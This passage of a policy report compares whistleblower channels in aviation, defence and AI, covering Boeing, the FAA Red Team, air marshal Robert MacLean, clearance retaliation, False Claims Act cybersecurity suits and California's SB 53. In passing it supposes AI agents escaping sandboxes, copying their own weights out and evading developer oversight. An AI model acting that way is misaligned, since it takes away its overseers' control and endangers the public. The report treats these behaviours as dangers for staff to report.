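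Boeing responded to the panel that it had taken important steps but had "more work to do" (ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)).

Boeing has since changed Speak Up. People who file a report can now follow its progress on a private page, and Boeing no longer assigns the report to their direct manager, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). This is an improvement, but the panel was worried about anyone in the same chain of command, and a rule that mentions only the direct manager might still let that manager's boss investigate.

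Reports to Boeing's Speak Up channel rose by 220% between 2023 and 2024, which Boeing regards as a sign of progress. Staff probably did become more willing to report, since the number of defects is very unlikely to have tripled in a year. But the rise followed a frightening accident and compulsory training for nearly 160,000 employees, so it may not reflect trust in Speak Up's new design. Boeing shows staff the outcomes of reports, but its public report gives only the increase in their number.

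Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026) has fuller figures for the separate ethics line. In the year to October 2025, people made 4,624 requests for an investigation, and 3,324 contained enough information to investigate. Boeing says 42% were substantiated. That rate covers all kinds of misconduct, so it doesn't measure how well the company handles warnings about aircraft.

The evidence is better for employees who work on the FAA's behalf, because an outside company surveys them each year. The share who said someone had interfered with their work fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. However, a third of those invited did not answer in 2024, and people who fear their managers may be less willing to fill in a survey. If 20% of those who did not answer had experienced interference, the true figure would be about 12.6%, close to the previous year's.

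Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Wisk, Boeing's air taxi subsidiary, says the company fired her in March 2025 after she filed two internal reports alleging that executives were pushing engineers to cut testing of flight-critical software to meet a launch date. The Spokesman-Review's *Wisk, Boeing’s air taxi firm, rushed software testing, ex-employee claims* reports that colleagues wrote to management urging it to heed her concerns. Boeing declined to comment on her lawsuit, and no court has yet tested her account.

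### Bogdan Dzakovic and the FAA's Red Team

Until late 2001 the FAA was responsible for airport security as well as air safety. It had a small undercover unit, the Red Team, that tried to smuggle weapons and fake bombs past screeners. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, said the team got through up to 90% of the time.

Dzakovic told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that managers had responded by ordering the team not to write up some results and not to return to the worst airports to see whether they had improved. He said the FAA also began telling airports in advance when the undercover tests would take place. He had been reporting his results to the FAA, which would look bad if they came out, and no other agency ran airport security at the time.

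In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, Dzakovic made a formal disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives reports from government employees and can require the head of a department to investigate. In 2003 the office announced that the inquiry had confirmed gross mismanagement of the Red Team and a substantial danger to the public. This supports his complaint that the FAA wasted the team's results, though it does not prove that anyone hid them on purpose. By then he worked for the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA), where, he said, managers had given him menial office tasks.

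The FAA probably could not have stopped the attacks by listening to him, because the rules in 2001 allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches. Even perfect screening would have let those knives through. He warned that screeners enforced the rules badly, and he was right about that whether or not the hijackers relied on it.

NASA's system would not have helped Dzakovic, because the FAA already had his results and knew which airports had failed. A report with the names removed would have contained less information than the FAA had.

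### Robert MacLean and the text message

In July 2003 the government warned air marshals, the armed officers who travel undercover on airliners, about a possible new hijacking plot. Within days the TSA sent them a text message cancelling all missions that required an overnight hotel stay. Robert MacLean, a marshal, thought the cancellations were illegal and would leave long flights unguarded when the risk was greatest. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, but came to believe that neither would act.

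He then told a reporter at MSNBC, who published the story without naming him. Members of Congress objected, and the TSA reversed the decision within about a day. The agency discovered his role later, after he appeared in disguise on television and colleagues recognised his voice. In 2006 it fired him for disclosing sensitive security information, a category that is restricted but not classified. The TSA had sent the message to the marshals' ordinary phones without marking it as sensitive, and formally labelled it that way only after firing him.

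The federal whistleblower law protects government employees who reveal a danger to the public, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the TSA's regulation against revealing such information did not count as "law". Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same statute, so "law" on its own had to mean something narrower. Otherwise an agency could remove its employees' protection by writing a rule.

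The two dissenting judges thought Congress had itself banned the disclosure by ordering the TSA to write the regulation. The government also warned that the ruling would let its many employees with access to such information decide for themselves what to reveal. The majority replied that Congress or the president could deal with that danger.

MacLean got his job back in 2015, nine years after losing it. The TSA dismissed him again in 2019 over alleged misconduct, which he called a pretext. The ruling interprets a law that covers only federal employees, so it would not help an engineer at a private AI company who broke a confidentiality agreement to warn the press.

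His choice was riskier than its outcome suggests. If the TSA had refused to back down, hijackers would have learned from the story which flights had no marshals. Those flights would also have been unguarded if he had kept quiet, but fewer people would have known. Going public made sense only if it was likely to change the decision before anyone could exploit the gap. He had looked for a confidential recipient with the power to overrule the TSA, and finding one would have removed the dilemma.

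### Honest mistakes, deliberate neglect and secret weaknesses

NASA can delete every name from a report because the remedy for an honest mistake rarely depends on who made it. A confusing sign, for example, can mislead pilots from any airline. But when an employer has knowingly neglected a danger, its name is the most important fact in the report. An investigator must be able to demand the employer's records, question its managers, and follow up with the person who reported the danger. People trust NASA with their mistakes because it has given up the means to do any of this.

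Alerts also depend on the recipient not already knowing about the hazard and wanting to fix it. Los Angeles airport willingly repainted an "X" after an alert. Staff had already warned OpenAI executives about poor monitoring, so those executives would have learned nothing new from a neutral agency's notice.

NASA's public database would also be a poor model for security reports, since the details in them can help an attacker. The operator of a similar system for AI companies would have to withhold each report until the weakness was fixed, and perhaps longer if other companies shared it. Removing names would protect the people who report less than it does in aviation. Thousands of airline pilots write to NASA every month, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and colleagues could often recognise an incident from a single technical detail.

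The waiver looks easier to transfer to AI companies. An engineer who loosens a sandbox's restrictions and forgets to restore them has made an honest mistake, but fear of punishment gives her good reason to restore them quietly and tell nobody. Her employer could promise not to discipline staff who promptly report unintentional lapses like this. Aviation's ten-day deadline would be far too long because an AI agent could escape the sandbox in minutes. The deadline might instead be a few hours after the employee notices the mistake.

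OpenAI says it already forgives mistakes made in good faith, but the dispute over Jasmine Wang's dismissal shows how hard it is to check that promise. A pilot in a similar dispute could show NASA's dated receipt and a published list of conditions, and the FAA would have to show which condition she had not met.

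## How defence staff and contractors report security failures

Defence workers in the United States have more reporting channels than nuclear or aviation workers, but the best evidence of a security failure in their industry is often classified. The law protects a report containing classified information only if it goes to someone authorised to receive it. That person must have a security clearance, which is government permission to see secrets up to a given level, and must also need the information for their job. Even an admiral with the highest clearance may not see the plans for an aircraft unless his work requires it.

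Suppose a network administrator at a missile maker finds that somebody has connected a server holding classified designs to the office network, and so to the internet. The network diagram that proves it is also classified. If she sends the diagram to a newspaper, she could go to prison, because the Espionage Act makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest. She can't show it to her own lawyer either, unless the lawyer has a clearance and the government's permission. Even if she reported the problem to the right official, she would create a new security failure by typing the details on her phone. The ruling that protected MacLean, the air marshal who went to a reporter, would not help her, because the text message he revealed was not classified.

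She can still report the problem without sending the diagram. She can tell an authorised recipient that she has a concern about a classified system and ask for a secure way to explain it. An investigator with the right clearance can then inspect the server.

### Where a report can go

The broadest route is the Defense Department's hotline, run by the department's inspector general. It takes reports from anyone, named or anonymous, and accepts classified details over the government's secure networks. (DoW OIG's *Guidance for the Use of DoW Secondary Titles* (2026) explains that the office has called itself the DoW OIG since April 2026, when it adopted the administration's secondary title, "Department of War". Its legal name is still the DoD OIG.) The inspector general can investigate a security failure and recommend a fix, but cannot order a commander to disconnect a server. Hotline staff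 also pass many reports to the part of the department they concern, which carries the same risk as the NRC's practice of asking nuclear operators to investigate themselves.

The other routes differ in whom they cover and what they offer someone who suffers retaliation:

| Route | Who may use it | Who investigates | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Whistleblower Protection Act | Members of the armed forces | The department's inspector general, or the one for their own service | Correction of their military record, but no right to sue |
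| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most civilian employees of the department | The Office of Special Counsel or the inspector general | Reinstatement and back pay, through a federal appeals board |
| Contractor law (10 U.S.C. 4701) | Employees of defence contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients | The department's inspector general | Reinstatement, back pay and damages, with a right to sue |
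| Intelligence route to Congress | Staff and contractors of intelligence agencies | An inspector general | None from the route itself, though separate rules forbid retaliation |
| Cleared contractors' duty to report | The company, usually through its security officer | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or the FBI | None, unless one of the other laws applies |

Service members get broad protection but a weak remedy. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act covers any lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general, on any subject. It protects a report to a commander only if the report concerns wrongdoing, such as a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger. Service members who suffer retaliation, which the military calls reprisal, have a year to complain. If the inspector general upholds the complaint, their service can remove a bad evaluation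 from their record, but they cannot sue for damages.

The Act also forbids anyone to stop a service member from contacting Congress or an inspector general, a violation the department calls restriction. DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a Navy captain at Pearl Harbor who gave a junior officer written orders to "not communicate" with "other entities" about certain matters. The captain broke the law because the orders did not exempt Congress and inspectors general. In another case, the office found that an Air Force colonel's words, combined with his rank and dismissive manner, would have discouraged a reasonable officer from continuing to write to Congress.

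The network administrator works for a private company, so she would rely on the contractor law. It protects her if she reports to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the official who oversees the contract, law enforcement, or someone in her company whose job is to deal with misconduct. Her report must concern gross mismanagement or waste, a breach of a law or rule related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Her case fits these terms well because somebody has broken a security rule that the government wrote into the contract.

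If her employer demotes her, she has three years to complain. If she complains on 1 March, the inspector general should finish investigating within 180 days, by 28 August, unless she agrees to an extension. The department then has 30 days to decide. If she has no decision by 27 September, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. Each side then has to prove the same things as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

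Retaliation against a contractor's employee can also start with the government customer. According to DoD OIG, in March 2026 the inspector general substantiated a complaint against Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, a contractor in Indiana. The complaint alleged that a civilian government employee had told the company to take a worker off a government contract after the worker made protected disclosures in a Navy investigation of that government employee. Under the contractor law, a company generally can't excuse reprisal by saying that an official asked for it, unless the official had authority to give the order and the order left the company no choice.

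Staff and contractors at intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to Congress, but a 1998 law requires them to go to an inspector general first. An urgent concern is a serious problem with an intelligence activity that involves classified information; disagreements over policy do not count. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible and send it to the agency head, who has another seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees after telling the agency head and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

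An agency head can hold up this process. In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, and passed it to the acting director of national intelligence. The director held it back after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern. Congress received it about a month after Atkinson had passed it on, and only after a public dispute. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. A report about weak protection of secrets would go through the same offices, although this complaint was not about a security failure.

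Companies that hold classified information must report security failures, whether or not anyone blows the whistle. The missile maker's security officer must tell the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency about any suspected loss of classified information and any significant weakness in the equipment that protects it, and must tell the FBI about suspected spying. A separate rule gives defence contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects sensitive but unclassified defence information. A company that hides a failure can lose its permission to do classified work, and the missile maker would then lose most of its business. But the missile maker also has a motive to decide that the connected server exposed nothing, so the rules also require companies to tell their staff that they may use the government's hotlines.

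### Losing a clearance

A manager can end a defence worker's career without dismissing her, because someone who loses her clearance cannot do classified work for any employer. A person who has reported a security failure is vulnerable to this because she has probably handled classified evidence, and a hostile manager can tell the security office that she mishandled it. The office may suspend her access for months while it investigates, and her employer may have no other work to give her.

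Courts seldom review clearance decisions because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, citing his criminal record and past drinking. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether Egan should have been given the clearance. The majority reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction of whether someone might betray secrets, and that the executive branch is better placed than an outside board to make it.

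Egan was not a whistleblower, but lower courts have applied the ruling to people who say they lost their clearance for reporting wrongdoing. The reasoning is less convincing in these cases because whether a manager acted out of revenge is a question about the past, which judges routinely decide. But a judge who finds revenge must still ask whether the government would have revoked the clearance anyway, and that requires the prediction the Supreme Court wanted to leave to the executive.

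A federal appeals court found a narrow way round this problem in *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a discrimination case. It held that an employee could sue if colleagues knowingly gave the security office false information, because the court could hear such a suit without reviewing the security office's judgement. The ruling would not help the network administrator if her manager reported a trivial lapse that really happened.

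President Obama barred agencies from using security clearance decisions to retaliate in a 2012 directive, and Congress put a similar ban into law in 2014. A worker who believes she lost her clearance in retaliation can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency. The 2014 law allows compensation of up to $300,000 but gives her no right to challenge the merits of the decision in court. The burden of proof is also lighter for the agency than for an employer under the contractor law. The agency wins if it probably would have revoked the clearance anyway, whereas a contractor that demoted her would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway.

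Inspectors general sometimes find that officials have abused the clearance system. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) substantiated a complaint that an official at the Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group in Maryland had recommended revoking a whistleblower's access to classified information as reprisal. The office did not substantiate another complaint, which alleged that officials had revoked someone's clearance for reporting to the inspector general about unidentified flying objects. The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, obtained the report on that complaint, but the names of the complainant and the agency were blacked out, so outsiders have little chance of checking the finding.

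### The inspector general's record

The Defense Department's hotline received 22,341 contacts and referred 9,609 cases, according to a summary by DoW OIG (2026) that seems to cover one year. About 15% of the allegations in those cases concerned reprisal or restriction, or roughly 1,400 if each case contained one allegation. The summary has no category for security failures, so it does not show how many people reported something like the connected server, or what happened when they did.

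Few reprisal complaints end in a finding for the complainant. From April to September 2025, the office closed nine reprisal investigations and substantiated one, against the manufacturer Honeywell. It also substantiated two of four restriction cases. With nine reprisal investigations, the true substantiation rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 48%. The figures exclude investigations that the military services ran and complaints that never reached an investigation. Complainants probably get something through settlements more often than through findings. The DoW OIG summary records 54 reprisal settlements through mediation.

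A finding in the complainant's favour may also change little. DoD OIG lists the status of its recommendations in four substantiated cases as of September 2025. In the Honeywell case and one at an Air Force base, officials were still reviewing what to do. The third case, against the contractor L.C. Industries, was waiting on a lawsuit. In the fourth, an Army general closed the matter without taking action against the person who had restricted a soldier in a military intelligence unit.

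The best evidence on delays comes from the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, though its audits are several years old. The target for both military and contractor cases was 180 days:

| Year | Average length of an investigation |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 526 days |
| 2015 | About 300 days |
| 2017 | 394 days (military and contractor cases) |
| 2018 | 541 days (military and contractor cases) |

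The first two figures come from the acting inspector general's testimony to Congress, reported by Federal News Network, in which he blamed chronic underfunding. The last two come from a GAO audit covered by Whistleblower Network News. About 85% of the office's reprisal and senior misconduct investigations in 2018 missed their deadlines, though the office met its targets for referring complaints on time and generally for the quality of its work, according to FEDweek's *Timeliness, Confidentiality Concerns Raised for DoD Whistleblowers*. Government Executive (2019) reported that the military services' inspectors general took an average of 17 to 84 days to notify the department's inspector general about a reprisal complaint.

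Cases brought by contractors' employees were also slow, taking an average of 285 days in the 2015 financial year, according to Constantine Cannon's *GAO Critiques DOD OIG Process for Investigating Whistleblower Retaliation*, a law firm's summary of another GAO audit. The same audit found that about 29% of the staff interviewed had seen colleagues or managers in the reprisal unit behave in ways they considered biased. A delay hurts a service member more than a contractor's employee, who can go to court after 210 days.

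The office also lost track of cases. Government Executive (2015) reported that the GAO looked at a random sample of 124 military cases and, in about 47% of those that ran past 180 days, found no sign of the required letter explaining the delay to the complainant. The office was meant to oversee the military services' reprisal investigations, but its computer system had no record of at least 22% of them.

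More recent figures suggest that the office now completes fewer investigations. It concluded 16 cases of senior misconduct, reprisal and restriction from April to September 2025, and DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) gives 15 for the following six months. That makes 31 in a year, compared with 73 in 2018. Mediation may explain some of the fall by resolving cases that would once have needed an investigation, which would be good news. The office may also have fewer investigators or reject more complaints at the start.

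### Who can dismiss the inspector general

The president appoints and can remove the Defense Department's inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, who held the post, along with other inspectors general. Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* counts at least 17 such dismissals that year and says over 70% of the inspector general posts needing Senate confirmation were vacant when it was written, up from 32% when Trump took office. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals broke the law, which requires advance notice to Congress, but she did not reinstate anyone.

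Trump has since appointed a permanent inspector general for the Defense Department, Platte Moring. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut the office's funding by 6% from its 2024 level, half the average cut for cabinet departments, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The acting inspector general reported that the department had not tried to interfere with the office's work between April and September 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but a president has little need to interfere in individual cases if he can dismiss the inspector general.

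On 30 September 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a gathering of senior officers that he was overhauling the inspector general process and that there would be no more anonymous complaints. The change could affect people with security failures to report. Baseless complaints do freeze some officers' promotions for a year, but anonymous complaints can also lead to investigations. Three of them, made within five days in May 2024, prompted the inspector general to investigate Major General Antonio Aguto, who commanded the American group supporting Ukraine's armed forces.

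### Suing on the government's behalf

Lawsuits under the False Claims Act leave the clearest public record on cybersecurity, because they produce court papers and identify the company and the sum of money involved. The Act dates from the Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of what the government recovers.

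The employee files the suit under seal in a federal court, so neither the public nor the company knows about it. She gives her evidence to the Justice Department, which has 60 days to investigate, but judges routinely extend this, often for years. The department then either takes over the case or leaves her to continue alone. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The employee generally gets 15–25% of the recovery if the government takes over and 25–30% if it does not. If her employer punishes her, she can sue separately for reinstatement and double back pay.

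To prove a false claim, the employee has to show that the company knowingly misled the government about its security, or recklessly ignored the truth, and that this mattered to the government's decision to pay. Weak security alone is not enough. Defence contracts make a false claim easier to prove than the investor fraud that Baig had to allege against Meta, because since 2020 many contractors have had to score themselves against a list of 110 security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110, and submit the result. An employee who knows the true score can compare it with the one the company submitted.

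Brian Markus joined Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, in 2014 as senior director of cybersecurity. He said its systems fell short of what its contracts with the Defense Department and NASA required, and that the company was misleading both customers about it. By his account, he refused to sign documents saying that the company complied, reported the matter to its ethics hotline, and lost his job in September 2015. He sued the next month. The Justice Department declined to take over the case in 2018, and he continued without it. Aerojet argued that it had told its customers it did not fully comply. The two sides settled on the second day of the trial, in April 2022.

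The case against MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, was simpler because the company had submitted a score. In January 2021 it gave itself 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a consultant told it the real figure was −142. An insider, Kevin Berich, sued in January 2023, and the government served a subpoena that March. MORSECORP corrected its score in June, eleven months after the consultant's finding.

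Two former senior members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity compliance team, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, sued the university in 2022. The government took over their case and alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the Pentagon had run no antivirus software until December 2021, because the professor in charge objected to it. The government also alleged that the university had submitted a score of 98 for a computing environment that did not exist. Georgia Tech replied that the research involved no confidential information, that the government had told it the restrictions did not apply, and that nobody had stolen any data.

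| Company | From suit to announced settlement | Sum | Employee's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 6 years 9 months | $9 million | $2.61 million (29%) |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | About 4 years | $8.4 million | $1.51 million (18%) |
| MORSECORP | 2 years 2 months | $4.6 million | $851,000 (18.5%) |
| Georgia Tech | 3 years 2 months | $875,000 | $201,250 (23%), for two people |

In the Raytheon case, which DoD OIG lists among its investigations, staff worked on 29 defence contracts using a network that allegedly lacked required protections. Markus received the largest percentage because he had continued his case without the government.

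Aerojet and Georgia Tech settled without admitting liability, so the claims against them remain allegations, while MORSECORP accepted responsibility for the facts about its scores. A settlement payment is not evidence that anyone fixed the weakness. MORSECORP had reported a score of 104 when an honest score was −142. Correcting the score made the record accurate but did not in itself make the company harder to break into. According to the government, the Georgia Tech laboratory installed antivirus software about seven months before the employees sued, so the suit cannot have caused that repair, though earlier complaints inside the university might have.

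The seal protects the government's investigation from a company that might destroy evidence, but it also means the company does not learn from the suit that it has a vulnerability to fix. An employee who finds the connected server should therefore report it through the security officer or the hotline at once, and use the lawsuit to hold the company to account later. Companies can also report violations themselves. A California defence contractor and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million in July 2025 over cybersecurity violations that they had disclosed voluntarily.

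An AI engineer could use the Act only if her employer had government money and had made false promises about security to get it. Several AI companies sell models to the Pentagon, but their contracts may require them to protect only the government's data, not the weights of their commercial models. The engineer with $1.2 million in unvested stock would need a recovery of about $6.7 million to break even if she received 18% of it, and only two of the four settlements were that large. Courts may also stop private people from bringing these suits. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that letting them do so is unconstitutional, because it gives them a power that belongs to officials whom the president appoints. The case went to appeal.

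### Dissent channels for a government AI project

Classified reporting would become a problem for AI researchers if the US government took over the development of the most advanced models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on expert interviews to consider what such a project would need, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a reporting channel because technical staff would be the first to know about a dangerous model, and because a thief could steal the weights, or a model could copy itself out, before any public release.

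Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel, a formal way for staff to object to a decision without going outside the organisation. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the NRC already have them. Some only make sure that leaders hear an objection, and barely require them to respond. She prefers a channel that has to resolve the dispute, and considers the NRC's process for its own technical staff the best example. A three-person panel, ideally made up of experts from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the case, and the objector can appeal. She suggests that the AI project's internal auditors could sit on the panel. The objector could also stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak for them.

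Unlike OpenAI's review of safety concerns, a panel would have to consider whether a decision was good, not just whether the right people made it. The surrogate is less promising because so few people in a secret project would know about any given weakness.

A panel would also be too slow to deal with a flaw that gives outsiders access to the model weights. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version of CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project would have to let both contractors and officials write such warnings. She would also let any member of staff halt a training run immediately, but more senior people would have to approve a pause of more than an hour.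 She accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks the approval requirement would limit the damage.

The law might not protect people who used the channel. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Office of Special Counsel has called existing law's coverage of dissent channels "untested", and she suggests that Congress name them in the Whistleblower Protection Act. Contractors could rely on the law that protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but experts disagree so much about AI risks that an engineer might struggle to show that a danger was specific. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover far more people, including some whose complaint was really a disagreement over strategy.

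Neither change would stop the project from taking away an engineer's clearance. An engineer who loses her job at a private AI company can look for similar work at a competitor. If the government ran the only project of its kind, an engineer who lost her clearance would have nowhere else to do the work, and under *Egan* a court would be unlikely to ask whether she had deserved to lose it.

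## What AI laws protect and where they send a report

Employees of AI companies now have a few laws written for their industry as well as general whistleblower laws, but each law leaves out some security failures. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Union's whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. New York's attorney general asked AI workers for reports in September 2026 and will enforce a new AI law, the RAISE Act, from January 2027. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

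| | California | European Union | New York | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, though only some may report a danger that breaks no law | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants | Current and former employees, contractors | Current and former employees, contractors |
| Which security failures | Breaches of law, or a risk of catastrophe | Breaches of the AI Act, including weak security for the most capable models | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Lapses that could let someone take leading AI technology, breaches of federal law, badly handled dangers |
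| Who receives the report | A manager, a colleague who can act, the attorney general, a federal authority | The employer, a national authority, the EU's AI Office, sometimes the public | A supervisor or a public body | A manager, a colleague who can act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| What the employer must provide | Notice of rights and, at large developers, an anonymous channel | An internal channel, at 50 or more workers | Notice of rights | Nothing |
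| Remedy for retaliation | Court orders, damages, legal fees | Varies by country | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### Who can use SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Other companies have probably qualified since.

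California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking, so any employee of these companies is protected when reporting a breach of SB 53. But only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The term means someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophes, and that a court may have to decide.

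Contractors have no protection under SB 53 unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. If the contractor with access to the unreleased weights reported his access to the company himself, the company could end his contract without breaking this law.

### Stolen weights that have harmed nobody

Suppose a contractor copies a model's weights, and an engineer on the security team finds the download in a log. She reports the theft to her director before anyone has used the copy, and the company demotes her.

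She could argue that she reported a danger. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The risk has to be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also has to involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
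- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition covers how a developer stores its models, so careless storage can count. But the engineer has to guess what the thief wants. She has a good argument if the model could help someone make a biological weapon and the thief might sell it to anybody, but almost none if the thief works for a rival that wants a better chatbot. LawAI points out that the definition also excludes an attack directed by a human, however large. If a gang used the stolen model to shut down hospitals and approved each step, the attack might therefore not count.

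SB 53 has two definitions of a critical safety incident, and they differ on stolen model weights. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the whistleblower chapter's definition, a theft that results in damage to or loss of property also counts. This wider definition helps the engineer show that she is a covered employee, because her job is to prevent such incidents, but it does not add theft to the list of things she can report.

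Her best argument is probably that the company broke its own promises. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. If the framework says that only staff who need the weights can open them, and a contractor with no need for them made a copy, the company has probably breached SB 53. Any employee can report that, even if the copy never harms anyone.

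The engineer's protection therefore depends on how the company worded its framework. A violation is easier to establish if the framework promises to limit access to named staff than if it promises only "appropriate measures". The company can weaken the wording, but it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.

The same argument could help an employee who reports unmonitored agents, as two OpenAI employees did before the attack on Hugging Face. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, including models that get around oversight. The employee would have a strong case if the framework promised good monitoring. Without such a promise, she would have to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at another AI company might well fall short of both.

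### California's anonymous channel and its remedies

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. It must update the reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. This goes further than OpenAI's published policy, under which someone below the board decides whether directors hear about a concern. But the deadlines are slow for security problems, because directors could learn of a vulnerability that exposes the model weights three months after an engineer reported it.

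An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. LawAI notes that someone who sincerely reports a poorly founded suspicion has no claim under this part of the law if her employer identifies and punishes her. SB 53 also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If a company opens the channel only to its covered employees and has 30 of them, it already knows that the reporter is one of those 30 people.

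An employee can also go to the attorney general, including through a state hotline. Her report is exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general can pass it to lawmakers or other agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. LawAI criticises the lack of any requirement to keep her identity confidential. SB 53 protects her even if the danger she reports breaks no law, but LawAI says the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in that case.

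The remedies are better than they first appear. The burden of proof favours the employee as much as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley, and she can ask a court for a temporary order before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If the order put her back in her job within weeks, her shares could keep vesting while the case continued. By comparison, Attaullah Baig's case against Meta was still at an early stage more than a year after he sued.

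The fine for retaliation, however, is at most $10,000. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is like a $2 fine for someone who earns $100,000 a year. Breaking the security promises in its framework can cost the company up to $1 million, a hundred times as much. But a retaliation lawsuit could cost it much more than the $10,000 fine.

### The case for narrow scope

LawAI argues for limiting who can report dangers on the grounds that the people who manage AI risks are likely to be the best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. This matters most if the recipient has few specialists. In an invented example, 200 safety and security staff send 40 reports a year, and 60% are right. Their 4,000 colleagues would send another 200 if the law protected them, and 15% would be right. The attorney general's office can examine 50 reports a year, which covers all those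 from the safety and security staff but only 50 of the combined 240.

| | Reports | Correct reports | Correct reports the office examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security staff only | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| All staff | 240 | 54 | About 11, if it picks at random |

Widening the law in this example more than doubles the number of correct reports but halves the number that anyone examines. This argument against widening is weaker if the office can sort reports, because it could read those from security staff first and be no worse off than before. The narrow scope also excludes people who notice failures during ordinary work. An engineer who builds a company's testing tools may know that a sandbox is open to the internet months before anyone on the safety team does.

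The threshold of more than 50 casualties is harder to defend. LawAI calls it unprecedented and warns that it may discourage reports, because an employee can rarely estimate how many people a new kind of failure would hurt. An engineer who finds a gap in a sandbox can describe it precisely but can only guess what an agent would do after getting out. Lawmakers limited the companies' duties to avoid burdening smaller firms, but that doesn't explain why an employee should have to predict a catastrophe before she can safely report a danger.

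### Europe has no death threshold

Under the AI Act, companies must provide adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for the hardware they run on. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If 400 employees can copy the model's weights and only 30 need to, the company may already be in breach, even if nobody has copied them. The engineer who finds the contractor's download therefore has a simpler case under the AI Act than under California's law.

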